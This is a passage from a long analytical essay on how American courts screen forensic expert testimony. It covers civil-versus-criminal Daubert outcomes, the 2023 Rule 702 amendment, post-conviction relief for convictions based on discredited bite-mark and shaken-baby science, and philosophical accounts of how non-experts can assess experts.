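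In forensic cases, the judge also has to decide which field the expert should come from. As under Frye, a judge would learn very little from another bite-mark examiner. Koehler advises judges to look to the broader scientific community, which in practice would mean appointing a statistician or experimental psychologist who can judge whether anyone has tested the method properly.

A panel like Pointer's would make sense for a method such as firearms comparison, because the same dispute comes up in case after case. The 2009 committee and PCAST have already done much of such a panel's work at no cost to the courts.

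## Why challenges succeed more often in civil than in criminal cases

In published rulings, judges seem to apply Daubert, which began as a lawsuit over a drug, strictly when a company could lose money and loosely when a defendant could go to prison. Judges' weak grasp of science is probably not the whole explanation, because it would make them screen experts about equally badly in every kind of case. One would expect judges to be stricter in criminal cases, because the law treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful award of damages and requires much stronger proof for a conviction.

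### Risinger's count

The law professor Michael Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, searched for every American opinion that cited Daubert between July 1993 and August 1999 and found almost 1,600. He read the criminal cases himself, and a research assistant read about half of the civil ones. The table shows how often each kind of challenge succeeded. For the appeals courts, success means that the challenger had won by the end of the appeal.

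| Who challenged whose expert | Federal appeals courts | Federal trial courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants against prosecution experts | 6 of 67 (9%) | 1 of 12, and only in part | 50 of 211 (24%) |
| Prosecutors against defense experts | 44 of 54 (81%) | 28 of 42 (67%) | about three-quarters of 70 |
| Civil defendants against plaintiffs' experts | nearly two-thirds | nearly two-thirds | 40% |
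| Plaintiffs against civil defendants' experts | just over half | less than half | about 40% |

Criminal defendants' few victories were also more limited than they appear. Of the six in the federal appeals courts, only one led to a new trial because the evidence was unreliable. In that case, police had used a portable breath-testing machine at the scene of a fatal crash. In three others, the judges agreed that an expert's testimony had gone too far but ruled that this hadn't affected the verdict. Ten defendants won appeals over the exclusion of their own experts, but only one of them got a new trial because of the exclusion.

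State courts were tougher on prosecutors, partly because they heard different evidence. Many of the defense victories there involved DNA, a roadside sobriety test, or psychologists who claimed that a child's behavior showed the child had been sexually abused.

Daubert also produced far more litigation in civil cases than in criminal ones. In the six years before Daubert, 29 published opinions from federal trial courts cited Frye, 12 of them in criminal cases. In the six years after, 649 cited Daubert, 65 of them in criminal cases.

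### Is the gap real?

The most lopsided figures come from a study of criminal appeals, *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup, Penrod and colleagues, 2002). Trial judges had admitted 95.8 percent of the prosecution experts in the sample and 7.8 percent of the defense experts. But defendants bring almost all criminal appeals, and they challenge rulings they lost, so the sample was bound to consist mostly of prosecution experts judges had admitted and defense experts judges had excluded.

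The appeals courts' decisions are more informative. They moved both figures about 11 percentage points in the defendants' favor, to 85.1 and 18.8 percent, but let most of the rulings stand. Even these decisions are weak evidence about forensic science, because about a third of the experts testified on police procedures, typically how drug dealers operate.

The Federal Judicial Center has noted that studies of this kind rely on published opinions. A judge who admits a fingerprint examiner after a short argument may never write an opinion. Risinger thought that a judge who completely excluded a prosecution expert would almost certainly write one, at least the first time this happened with a given method. If he was right, defense victories are even rarer in unpublished rulings than in published ones.

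Judges could exclude challenged experts more often in civil cases even if they applied the same standard in criminal ones. Suppose they exclude 80 percent of challenged experts who are unreliable and 10 percent of those who are reliable. If 80 of every 100 challenged civil experts are unreliable, judges will exclude 66 of the 100. If only 10 of every 100 challenged prosecution experts are unreliable, judges will exclude 17. Criminal defense lawyers might well challenge reliable experts more often than civil lawyers do, because a client facing prison has little to lose by trying, while a company pays for every motion its lawyers file.

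Risinger raised this possibility himself. It can't explain everything, because prosecutors in those years used bite marks and microscopic hair comparison, and judges admitted both.

The claims also differ in how much they have been studied. An expert who says that a drug causes birth defects has to contend with studies of the mothers who took it. Hardly anyone had studied bite marks, so a defense lawyer had little research to cite against bite-mark testimony, and judges seem to notice contrary evidence more readily than missing evidence. According to *(Why) Are Civil and Criminal Expert Evidence Different?* (Dwyer, 2007), some courts have even made defendants prove that the prosecution's identification evidence is unreliable.

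*A Tale of Two Dauberts* (Seaman, 2013) makes a fairer comparison by looking at the same kinds of expert, in handwriting and fire, in both civil and criminal cases in federal courts. In criminal cases, judges admitted the prosecution's handwriting expert in 40 of 44 written opinions, though in nine of the 40 they barred the expert from naming the writer. In civil cases, they excluded the handwriting expert in seven of 11. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few cases. Prosecutors may have had better examiners, since they can use government laboratories, but many of the criminal cases also involved the especially hard task of identifying the author of a short and possibly disguised piece of writing.

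Fire experts did about equally well in both kinds of case. Judges admitted the prosecution's expert without restriction in five of six criminal cases and admitted fire experts outright in 98 of 135 civil cases (73 percent), though six cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Seaman suggests that fire investigation had become easier to judge because researchers could burn a room and see whether a supposed sign of arson appeared.

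Civil judges aren't always harder on plaintiffs than on defendants. Sundararaman and Tyler reviewed nearly 1,300 rulings from 2015 to 2020 on experts who estimated damages in patent and other intellectual property cases. Judges excluded 24 percent, with no significant difference between the two sides. The gap in success rates between civil and criminal cases is probably real for handwriting evidence, and likely for other old forensic methods, but Risinger's percentages don't measure its size.

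### What could explain it

Challenges succeed more often in civil cases partly because the parties bringing them have more money. A drug company facing thousands of lawsuits can pay several scientists to attack one plaintiff's expert, then reuse their work in every later case. Most criminal defendants can't pay for even one. In Risinger's sample of federal trial-court opinions, defendants challenged prosecution experts only 12 times, while prosecutors challenged defense experts 42 times. About one in five challenges in the state courts concerned the roadside test in which police watch a driver's eyes for jerking. Risinger attributes this to middle-class drivers who badly want to keep their licenses and can afford to fight, and Dwyer repeats his explanation.

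Groscup and colleagues found that judges admitted experts at similar rates whether the defendant had a public defender or a private lawyer. They found this reassuring about public defenders. I'm less reassured, because a defendant who hires a private lawyer may have no money left to hire a scientist, and the study couldn't detect cases where a lawyer could have challenged an expert but didn't.

Criminal defendants also tend to learn less about the expert before trial. In federal civil cases, each side normally gets a full written report from the other's expert and can question the expert under oath. Federal prosecutors had to provide only a summary until the rules changed in December 2022. In one of the six defense victories Risinger counted, the prosecution's expert planned to estimate the ages of people in photographs using sharp color images, but prosecutors had given the defense fuzzy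 black-and-white copies. The judge limited the prosecutors to those copies, which were too poor for the method to work.

Guilty pleas keep most forensic evidence from reaching a hearing, but their effect on the success rate of challenges is harder to predict. If prosecutors offer generous deals when their expert is weak, the challenges that reach a judge will mostly be poor ones, and defendants will lose a larger share of them.

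Elections can't be the main reason challenges succeed less often in criminal cases. Federal judges hold office for life, yet in Risinger's count they sided with prosecutors more often than state judges did. State judges may still worry about seeming soft on crime, because many have to win elections and some used to be prosecutors. Having worked as a prosecutor could influence judges in both systems, but these studies didn't test it.

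Long precedent influences judges. In *United States v. Llera Plaza*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania found that fingerprint comparison didn't meet Daubert's criteria for testing, peer review and standards. The judge still thought it "unwarrantably heavy-handed" to exclude the evidence after a century of use, and only barred examiners from declaring a match. Prosecutors said this limit would seriously compromise their work, and the judge lifted it in 2002. But civil judges usually excluded handwriting experts, even though they could have cited equally old rulings in those experts' favor.

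Deference on appeal is also a weak explanation, because the lenient standard from Joiner covers both civil and criminal rulings, though appeals courts may apply it differently in practice. Giannelli cites a passage in the 2009 National Academies report that found them more willing to second-guess trial judges in civil cases. They can also uphold a conviction by calling a mistake harmless, meaning that the other evidence was strong enough without the expert. Risinger called harmless error a "universal solvent" that undid many defendants' victories. A trial judge who admits a doubtful prosecution expert therefore runs little risk of reversal, while excluding the expert might defeat the prosecution's case.

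Dwyer offers an explanation that fits the handwriting results better. Judges expect civil experts, especially plaintiffs' experts, to favor whoever is paying them, but may see the prosecution's examiner as an impartial public servant. That trust would lead a judge to treat the same method differently in civil and criminal cases, though the FBI's hair examiners and Charles Smith show how misplaced it can be.

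Companies also campaigned for stricter limits on expert testimony in civil cases, and nobody with comparable influence campaigned for them on behalf of criminal defendants. Peter Huber's 1991 book *Galileo's Revenge*, which popularized the phrase "junk science", was almost entirely about lawsuits. In Georgia, advocates of limits on lawsuits persuaded the legislature to adopt the Daubert standard for civil cases in 2005. When the state rewrote its evidence code a few years later, it kept an old provision that expert opinions in criminal cases "shall always be admissible", though Georgia courts had long required some proof that a scientific technique was sound.

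Seaman defended Georgia's open use of a stricter test for expert testimony in civil cases than in criminal ones. She thought judges would never hold prosecutors to the civil standard, and that pretending they would made weak evidence look scientifically vetted. Her description of what judges do is persuasive, but an openly lax rule would stop defendants from citing Daubert on appeal, which they can at least do when it applies to criminal cases.

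### How a forensic reform became a general one

The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 could have narrowed the gap, because it began with concern about forensic evidence. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra recalls that Eric Lander, who co-chaired PCAST's project, phoned him in 2016. Lander wanted the rules committee to publish standards for forensic testimony in an explanatory note. Capra told him that the committee could write a note only when it amended a rule, so Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" and attach a long note.

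After a symposium in 2017, Capra drafted a separate rule with Lander's help. A prosecutor offering a forensic expert would have had to satisfy Rule 702 and also show that:

1. empirical studies had found the method repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use;
2. the witness had demonstrated the ability to apply it reliably, and had done so in this case;
3. the witness was stating the meaning of a match accurately, based on empirical evidence.

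Bite-mark comparison could not have met the first condition, and few firearms examiners had taken a test hard enough to meet the second.

The committee rejected the draft for three reasons. It overlapped with Rule 702, so judges would probably have fallen back on the familiar wording. Nobody had defined "forensic", so it wasn't clear whether the word covered arson investigation. Members also thought it would look bad to single out one field when judges admitted questionable experts from others. The definition problem was real, but the committee could have solved it by limiting the rule to feature comparison. The worry about singling out forensic science seems weaker to me, because PCAST had shown that the field had a particular problem.

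The committee also rejected a manual of best practices, partly because most courts had kept following precedent after the 2009 and PCAST reports. The Justice Department's opposition also helped defeat the proposed ban on overstated conclusions. Capra writes that since 1996 only one amendment to the evidence rules has passed over the department's objection. The department prosecutes every federal criminal case, so one side in those cases has unusual influence over the rules.

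Meanwhile, a law review article had drawn the committee's attention to a different problem, which was that some judges left flaws in an expert's data or application of methods for the jury to weigh. Correcting this practice became the amendment's main purpose. Only two parts of Lander's request remained, a small change in wording and a passage in the note, which the Justice Department helped write line by line. Plaintiffs' lawyers objected most loudly to the amendment, many on the ground that courts presumed expert testimony to be reliable. Capra saw this argument as proof that the amendment was necessary.

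### Rulings since the amendment

Civil defense lawyers have been the most enthusiastic about the result. In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) count ten federal appeals courts that arguably now enforce the rule as the committee intended. They wrote for a meeting of the IADC, an association of lawyers who defend companies and insurers, so they have an interest in persuading judges that strict enforcement is now the norm.

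Their examples include *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), in which the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, threw out a judgment of more than $20 million because the damages expert's opinion lacked sufficient support. Other appellate opinions have been more permissive. In August 2025 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit restored an expert whom a trial judge had excluded from a suit against Union Carbide. The majority treated doubts about the facts behind the opinion as a question for the jury, which is close to the reasoning the committee had called incorrect. The Sixth Circuit upheld an exclusion but repeated the old line that judges should reject experts only in exceptional cases.

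There is much less sign of change in criminal cases. Mickus and colleagues list 23 rulings as the strongest support for the amended rule, and the only criminal one is *United States v. Hudak* (2025), in which the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert. Convicted defendants bring nearly all criminal appeals, so when an appeals court upholds an exclusion, the expert is usually the defense's. The only other criminal appeal they discuss is *United States v. Jackasal* (2025), in which the Eleventh Circuit upheld the admission of testimony that a substance was fentanyl. That ruling was probably right, because chemists have reliable ways to identify drugs, but it doesn't show how judges will treat a method with weak support.

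A list compiled by civil lawyers could easily miss criminal rulings, and appellate decisions applying a new rule take years to appear. The clearest recent restrictions on prosecution experts, in firearms cases such as *Tibbs* and *Abruquah*, came before the amendment took effect in December 2023, and the judge in *Graham* admitted the examiner's testimony after it did. To find out whether criminal courts have become stricter, somebody would have to repeat Risinger's count for the years before and after the amendment, preferably using court dockets to include rulings that judges never explained in an opinion.

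## Reopening convictions that rest on discredited science

Stricter screening protects only people who have not yet been tried. A prisoner whose jury heard a bite-mark examiner in 1985 needs post-conviction relief, in which a court reopens the conviction after the ordinary appeals have ended. Prisoners often seek it through a petition for habeas corpus, which makes the state justify holding them. Courts often refuse, even when hardly anyone still defends the science.

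### Why convictions outlast their science

Once the appeals are over, the burden of proof moves from the prosecution to the prisoner. The prisoner has to file on time, usually gets one chance to raise each claim, and typically has to show that the new information would probably have changed the verdict.

The main justification for these rules is finality. Witnesses die and memories fade, so a retrial after 30 years may be less accurate than the original trial, and victims' families need the case to end. This is a good argument when a prisoner presents a new alibi witness, but it is weaker when the only new information is that an expert's method doesn't work, because a judge can reread the old transcript without the expert's testimony and assess the remaining evidence.

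Most states allow a new trial for newly discovered evidence, but those rules suit a missing witness better than a change in science. Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the U.S. Supreme Court explained in a 2024 statement on an Alabama case that science usually changes gradually, so it's hard to say when a prisoner could have discovered that a method was unreliable. If he files when the first doubts appear, a court may find them too tentative, but if he waits for a consensus, it may rule that he filed too late.

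Courts also give little weight to evidence that merely impeaches a witness, or gives jurors a reason to disbelieve him, and some courts treat the discrediting of an entire method as mere impeachment. The new science is also rarely evidence of innocence. A study of bite marks can show that the jury shouldn't have heard the dentist's testimony, but it can't show that another man was the killer, as a DNA test can.

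The U.S. Constitution doesn't clearly help prisoners convicted on discredited science. Prosecutors violate it when they knowingly use false testimony, but most who relied on discredited methods believed their experts. Prisoners can also rarely argue that their trial lawyers were constitutionally ineffective for failing to cite research that nobody had done yet.

A prisoner convicted on discredited forensic testimony can argue that it made his whole trial fundamentally unfair. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that this argument can succeed, one of them in Han Tak Lee's arson case, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The Court also hasn't decided whether the Constitution forbids executing someone who proves his innocence after a fair trial. Blaine Milam raised both questions in his *Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2025) before Texas executed him that September.

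### Texas's article 11.073

In 2013 Texas became the first state to pass a law for prisoners in this position. Under article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, a prisoner must show that:

1. relevant scientific evidence now contradicts the science the state relied on, and wasn't available at the time of trial;
2. the new evidence would have been admissible;
3. if the jury had heard it, the jury would more likely than not have reached a different verdict.

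The prisoner doesn't have to prove that he is innocent, but he loses if the judge thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that a properly informed jury would have acquitted him.

The law worked well for Steven Chaney. At his 1987 murder trial, experts told the jury that a mark on a victim's arm matched his teeth. In 2018 the Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, found that new studies discredited nearly all of that testimony. The court called the bite mark the "linchpin" of the case and overturned the conviction.

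Charles Flores was less successful. Before his 1999 trial, a neighbor of the murder victim told police that she had seen two white men with long hair enter the house. Flores is Hispanic and had short hair. A police officer who had never hypnotized anyone before hypnotized the neighbor. She didn't pick Flores out of a photo lineup, but she identified him in court 13 months after the crime. Texas has since banned testimony obtained through police hypnosis. *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate's hypnosis appeal* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the Court of Criminal Appeals still declined to review his claim, partly because his evidence wasn't newly available, and that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his appeal in June 2026.

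The availability rule is meant to stop prisoners from saving up evidence for later. But if good research on hypnosis already existed in 1999, the jury convicted Flores on testimony that science already contradicted, and the age of that research doesn't make the conviction sounder. Courts elsewhere have been more receptive to research on memory. In June 2026, a judge relied on it to overturn the 1975 conviction of Ervin Harris, who had spent 42 years in prison (Oladeji, 2026, *Judge overturns 1975 conviction of Alabama man*).

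According to The Texas Tribune, nobody on death row had won a new trial under article 11.073 as of October 2025. The Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, called its July 2024 study of the law *An Unfulfilled Promise*. A bill to strengthen the law passed the Texas House in 2025 but died in the Senate.

### California and other states

California changed its law in 2014 after a case much like Chaney's. A jury had convicted William Richards in 1997 of murdering his wife, partly on bite-mark testimony that the expert later withdrew. In 2012 the state's supreme court refused to overturn the conviction because, under the law at the time, the expert's retraction didn't make the original testimony "false evidence". The 2014 change expanded that term to cover expert opinions that the expert has repudiated or that later research has undermined. In 2016 the same court overturned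 Richards's conviction.

The California definition doesn't require that the new science was unavailable at trial. The standard of proof is also easier to meet. The prisoner must show it is "reasonably probable" that the false evidence affected the outcome, which California courts read as a reasonable chance, even one below 50 percent. The judge who saw a 40 percent chance of acquittal could therefore grant relief in California but not in Texas.

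Sotomayor also listed Connecticut, Wyoming, Michigan and Nevada among the states that had acted, and Oregon has since passed the law that freed Robert Lyons. Bowers (2026) notes in *Forensics* that the Oregon Department of Justice agreed that the court should vacate his conviction. A prisoner's chances improve greatly when the state's lawyers accept that the science was bad.

### Andrew Roark and Robert Roberson

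Shaken baby syndrome has been the hardest test of the Texas law. Doctors traditionally based the diagnosis on a "triad" of bleeding around the brain, bleeding at the back of the eyes and brain swelling. Many believed that only violent shaking could explain all three in a child with no history of a serious accident, and that a shaken child would collapse at once. The diagnosis was therefore evidence both that a crime had occurred and that the last person with the child had committed it.

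Andrew Roark, a Dallas man, received a 35-year sentence in 2000 after a diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome. He left prison on bond in 2012. In October 2024, after prosecutors had conceded that he deserved relief, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals overturned his conviction because the science on shaking had changed.

Robert Roberson's lawyers call his case "materially indistinguishable" from Roark's, but prosecutors have opposed him throughout. In 2003 a jury sentenced Roberson to death for murdering his chronically ill two-year-old daughter, Nikki Curtis. The Court of Criminal Appeals stayed his execution in 2016 and sent his claims back to the trial court. After a hearing, the trial judge recommended against relief, and the higher court agreed in January 2023.

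Roberson tried again in August 2024 with new medical evidence. On September 11, the court dismissed his application as an abuse of the writ "without reviewing the merits" (order reproduced in Sween and Rolls, 2024, *Appendices A-I to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The next month it ruled for Roark, and about a week later it again rejected Roberson on procedural grounds. Texas would probably have executed him on October 17, but a committee of state legislators subpoenaed him the day before, which led the Texas Supreme Court to order a delay.

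The state rescheduled Roberson's execution for October 16, 2025. On October 9 the Court of Criminal Appeals voted 5–4 to stay it and told the trial court to reconsider the case in light of *Roark*. Judge Bert Richardson wrote that once a death sentence is carried out, "hindsight is useless." The court didn't decide whether Roberson should get a new trial, and it dismissed his separate claim that he was innocent.

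### Is it a shaken baby case?

The dissenting judges had a serious factual argument. According to a summary by TDCAA (2025), the Texas prosecutors' association, Judge Gina Parker wrote that the court didn't need to consider shaken baby syndrome at all, because this was a "blunt-force trauma" case. Nikki had a "boggy" spot on her head, two kinds of bleeding outside the skull, bruises on her face and ears, and a tear in her mouth. Parker thought shaking couldn't explain these injuries and that Nikki had obviously been beaten to death. If so, new research on shaking wouldn't contradict the evidence that convicted Roberson, and article 11.073 wouldn't help him.

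Judge Mary Lou Keel objected to the remand on other grounds. She thought that Roberson hadn't shown that his evidence was newly available or would have mattered, and that the court was rewarding him for repeatedly raising the same challenge.

Parker's list of injuries is a serious problem for the defense, but the legal question is what the jury would have done with better science, and that depends on what the prosecution told jurors. Richardson wrote that the prosecution had presented "blunt force" in a way that let jurors equate it with shaking. Roberson's current lawyers also say that his trial lawyers conceded the shaking diagnosis against his wishes. If so, the concession suggests that shaking mattered to the case against him.

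His lawyers also offer another explanation for the injuries. Their experts say that Nikki had undiagnosed pneumonia and that doctors had given her drugs that suppressed her breathing, which made her brain swell. They say the infection progressed to sepsis and caused a bleeding disorder that made her bruise easily, and they read her head scans as showing a single minor impact. This account requires several things to have gone wrong at once, but that may well happen in a very sick child. A judge can't decide between this account and Parker's without hearing from the doctors.

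### The medical dispute

Critics of the diagnosis, including the experts Roberson's lawyers cite, argue that many diseases and accidents can produce the triad. They say shaking violent enough to cause it should also injure the neck, and no study has shown that shaking alone can cause all three findings. Video recordings have confirmed that short falls can kill, a question that divided the experts in Ontario's Timmins case. A child can also seem well for hours or days before collapsing, so the last person with the child may not have caused the collapse.

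Most pediatric organizations still defend the diagnosis, which they now call abusive head trauma, a name that covers blows as well as shaking. In a 2018 consensus statement supported by the American Academy of Pediatrics, Arabinda Choudhary and colleagues wrote that the condition is medically well established, and that doctors diagnose it from the child's history, examination, scans and laboratory tests after ruling out diseases that mimic it. They also complained that defense experts were bringing speculative theories to court.

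Both sides now say that doctors must rule out other causes before blaming abuse, but they disagree about how often the diagnosis is right after doctors have done so. Nobody can measure this well, because there is seldom independent proof of what happened to the child. Some pediatricians rely on confessions, but a parent who hears that medical evidence proves abuse may confess for the same reasons as an arson suspect.

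Courts can recognize that some old testimony was too strong without settling this dispute. An expert who told a jury that the triad proved shaking claimed more than the 2018 statement supports. Sotomayor noted that the exoneration registry included more than 30 people whose convictions had rested partly on the diagnosis. Like other counts of exonerations, this count isn't an error rate.

### Roberson's case since the stay

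Deborah Oakes Evans, the trial judge from Roberson's earlier hearing, stepped aside in November 2024 without giving a specific reason, according to The Texas Tribune's *Trial judge in Robert Roberson's death row case agrees to recusal* (2024). A month after the stay, the two sides were disputing the next steps, and the judge then in charge wanted more information before deciding whether to hold an evidentiary hearing, according to FOX 4's *Robert Roberson's execution in limbo as Texas judge considers next steps* (2025).

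In April 2026 Judge Austin Reeve Jackson held a status hearing, agreed to review the evidence, and asked for written arguments by May 29. KTBB's *Court to review Roberson’s case* (2026) quotes Travis Bragg of the attorney general's office as conceding, "The science has changed since the time of trial." Bragg argued that Roberson should still lose because his latest application did not rely on any scientific change since his earlier ones.

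Bragg may be right about the rule, but it would leave Roberson worse off for having gone to court in 2016. A prisoner with the same evidence who had waited until after *Roark* could have made the claim for the first time.

Roberson's lawyers filed their arguments in June. The state missed the revised June 12 deadline and asked for more time, according to KTBB's *New development for death row inmate*. On December 4 his lawyers were still asking for a conference to schedule an evidentiary hearing, as KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing* reports.

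Meanwhile, they have been sending the court news of similar cases. That September, a Texas court dismissed the case against Chandler Horak after the prosecutor consulted a forensic expert and the medical examiner. A Georgia judge ordered a new trial for Danyel Smith in July. Smith won bond after more than 23 years in prison while prosecutors appeal, according to WSB-TV's *Father granted bond after new trial ordered in alleged shaken baby death* (2026). These cases show that courts and prosecutors are taking the new research seriously, but don't establish how Nikki died.

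### Charles McCrory and the federal courts

Sotomayor's statement concerned Charles McCrory, whom an Alabama jury convicted in 1985 of murdering his wife, Julie Bonds. Richard Souviron, one of the odontologists in the Bundy case, had testified that McCrory's teeth made the marks on her arm. McCrory's trial lawyer told Segura and Smith that his own dentist had sat through the testimony and found it preposterous.

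McCrory first challenged the bite mark evidence in 2002, citing a magazine article in which Souviron said that nobody could make a positive identification from a bite mark. The state court dismissed the petition. McCrory filed again in 2020, and this time Souviron fully recanted. Prosecutors replied that the earlier challenge barred him from making another, according to The Intercept (2022). They also offered him a sentence of time served, which would have freed him, if he pleaded guilty, but he refused.

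At a hearing in April 2021, two forensic dentists testified without pay that the injury wasn't a human bite. The state answered with the 1985 trial transcript. Judge Lex Short ruled against McCrory the following February, signing findings that prosecutors had drafted, according to the Southern Center for Human Rights, which represents him. Short treated the new testimony as mere impeachment and thought jurors would probably have convicted McCrory anyway on the circumstantial evidence. He counted the mold of McCrory's teeth as part of that evidence, reasoning that jurors could have compared it with the mark themselves.

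This repeats the mistake in *People v. Marx* in a worse form. The judges in *Marx* at least had expert testimony that the wound was a bite. Short relied on jurors to match a man's teeth to an injury even though the only expert evidence at the hearing was that teeth had not caused it.

Alabama's Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the ruling, finding that McCrory hadn't shown that the result of his trial "probably would have been different" (Alabama Public Radio, 2024). His lawyers then pointed out that one of the judges had written the state's brief against him in 1986. She withdrew, and the court issued the same opinion without her.

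In July 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Sotomayor voted with the majority because lower federal courts had not yet sufficiently considered McCrory's constitutional claim, but she urged Congress and state legislatures to act without waiting for the Court. Her caution is understandable, but it did little to help McCrory, who had already been in prison for almost 40 years.

McCrory then turned to federal habeas corpus, a route made difficult by a 1996 law, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. State prisoners generally have one year to file. A federal judge can overturn a state court's ruling on a constitutional claim only if the ruling was unreasonable, not just wrong, and the judge usually has to measure that against existing Supreme Court decisions. A prisoner convicted on bad science has trouble meeting that test because the Supreme Court has never said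 that such a conviction violates the Constitution.

Judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. vacated McCrory's conviction anyway on September 21, 2026, calling the case against him "thin" and bite-mark analysis "nothing more than rank speculation." He gave Alabama six months to begin a retrial or release McCrory. In October the state asked Huffaker to reconsider, and late that month McCrory was still in prison, awaiting a decision on bond. Chaney, convicted after a similar trial, had won relief eight years earlier because Texas had a law that fit his claim.

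### Who has to tell the prisoners

A prisoner can't use any of these laws if he doesn't know that the science in his case has changed. No American official has a general duty to search old cases and tell him. Prosecutors must disclose favorable evidence before trial, but in *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to extend that constitutional duty past conviction.

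Since 2008 the American Bar Association's model ethics rules have required prosecutors to disclose any new, credible and material evidence they learn of that creates a reasonable likelihood that a convicted person is innocent. Only some states have adopted this rule, and it is poorly suited to discredited science, because a prosecutor can argue that a flawed method doesn't make any particular person likely to be innocent.

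Notification depends on who has the files and whether anyone makes them search those files. The FBI could trace many of its hair cases because its own laboratory had done the work, and the Justice Department agreed not to hold missed deadlines against defendants in federal cases. It could not make that promise for state prosecutors, who had brought most of the cases. In the Dookhan scandal, prosecutors had to sort through the cases, so thousands of people got relief without filing anything.

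Bite-mark cases are harder to find because the examiners were mostly dentists in private practice, and no central laboratory kept a list. Defense organizations can search published appeals, but a defendant who pleaded guilty after hearing that his teeth matched probably never appealed. Even if someone finds and contacts him, he has no constitutional right to a lawyer to help him reopen the case.

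## How an outsider can judge an expert

Judges and jurors often have to decide whether to believe an expert whose reasoning they can't follow. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In 1901 Learned Hand, who later became a federal judge, raised the same problem about trials. He asked how jurors, who need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, can choose between two who disagree.

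An outsider can try to settle the disputed question directly or assess the people answering it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls the direct approach extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them such an advantage. Most philosophers who have written about the problem have therefore looked for ways to assess the experts.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

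The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that an outsider's trust needn't be blind. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed, listening to someone describe the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You have learned nothing new about the traffic, but you now have a good reason to doubt the speaker. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that an outsider might use in this way:

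1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. whether other experts agree;
3. credentials, and other appraisals by people who know the field;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

An outsider usually can't check an expert's premises, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thought this was some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He put less trust in quick, smooth answers because a well-coached witness can also give them.

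**Agreement.** A second expert's support is useful only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Let X and Y mean that the first and second experts believe a claim H. Their combined likelihood ratio is:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If the first expert believes the claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false, the ratio of those two rates is 9. An equally reliable expert who works independently and also believes the claim raises the combined ratio to 81. But an expert who goes along with the first 80 percent of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, contributes a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio stays at 9 no matter how many such experts agree.

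Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, since a certifying body mostly confirms that a candidate has mastered the methods and beliefs its members share. A certificate in bite-mark comparison shows that other bite-mark examiners approve of the holder's work. If nobody has tested their method, the certificate doesn't show that it works.

**Interests.** Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of studies funded by drug companies. Experts can also be biased without being dishonest. In an experiment that Saks (2023) mentions, researchers paid 108 experts to review the same case files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than did those who believed they were working for the defense. A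 bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to detect, because every expert the outsider consults may have it.

Goldman thought an expert's **track record** might be the best evidence of all. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. If the astronomer keeps being right about questions with many possible answers, luck becomes a poor explanation. Goldman conceded that jurors can't collect a witness's record themselves. In forensic work there is often no record to collect, as with Vasquez's fires.

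### Is a lucky verdict good enough?

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer had been more pessimistic in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). When two scientists contradict each other and the judge can't follow either, the judge can compare their credentials. But weighing credentials properly takes knowledge of the field, and each side can usually find someone impressive. The judge can also go by demeanor, but lawyers pay well for witnesses who seem convincing. A judge who chooses on these grounds might pick the right expert, but only by luck.

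Brewer thought courts owe the parties a decision by someone who understands the reasons for it, a duty he called intellectual due process. He concluded that whoever decides a scientific question in court needs scientific competence as well as legal authority. Beecher-Monas (2000) took up his phrase in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, a primer for judges, and complained that many judges ignored the science when screening experts.

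Brewer's argument works well against relying on credentials and demeanor but less well against relying on a track record. A sailor can have excellent reasons to trust a tide table without knowing how it was calculated. Similarly, a judge who relies on an examiner's results in a hard test isn't choosing arbitrarily, even if the judge could never do the examiner's comparison. But the judge does have to understand the test, which still requires some scientific knowledge.

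### Learn from the expert or defer?

In 1993, Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller said courts can either have experts educate jurors until they can reason about the subject themselves, or have jurors defer to the experts' opinions. American courts officially prefer education. Oklahoma courts, for example, tell jurors they needn't surrender their own judgment to a witness because of the witness's training.

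In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), the law professor Edward Cheng thinks a trial is far too short for jurors to learn enough to judge an expert. He suggests that they may not need 10,000 hours of study but surely need more than ten. As an example of amateurs overreaching, he cites a 1996 appeal about whether a nicotine patch had caused a heart attack. Judge Richard Posner, a former law professor, upheld the exclusion of testimony from Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, because it lacked scientific rigor. Cheng finds it "utterly bizarre" for a law professor to correct a medical professor on medicine.

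Deferring to eminent doctors is also risky. Charles Smith had an impressive hospital title, and the judge who recognized the flaws in his testimony in the Timmins case had no medical training.

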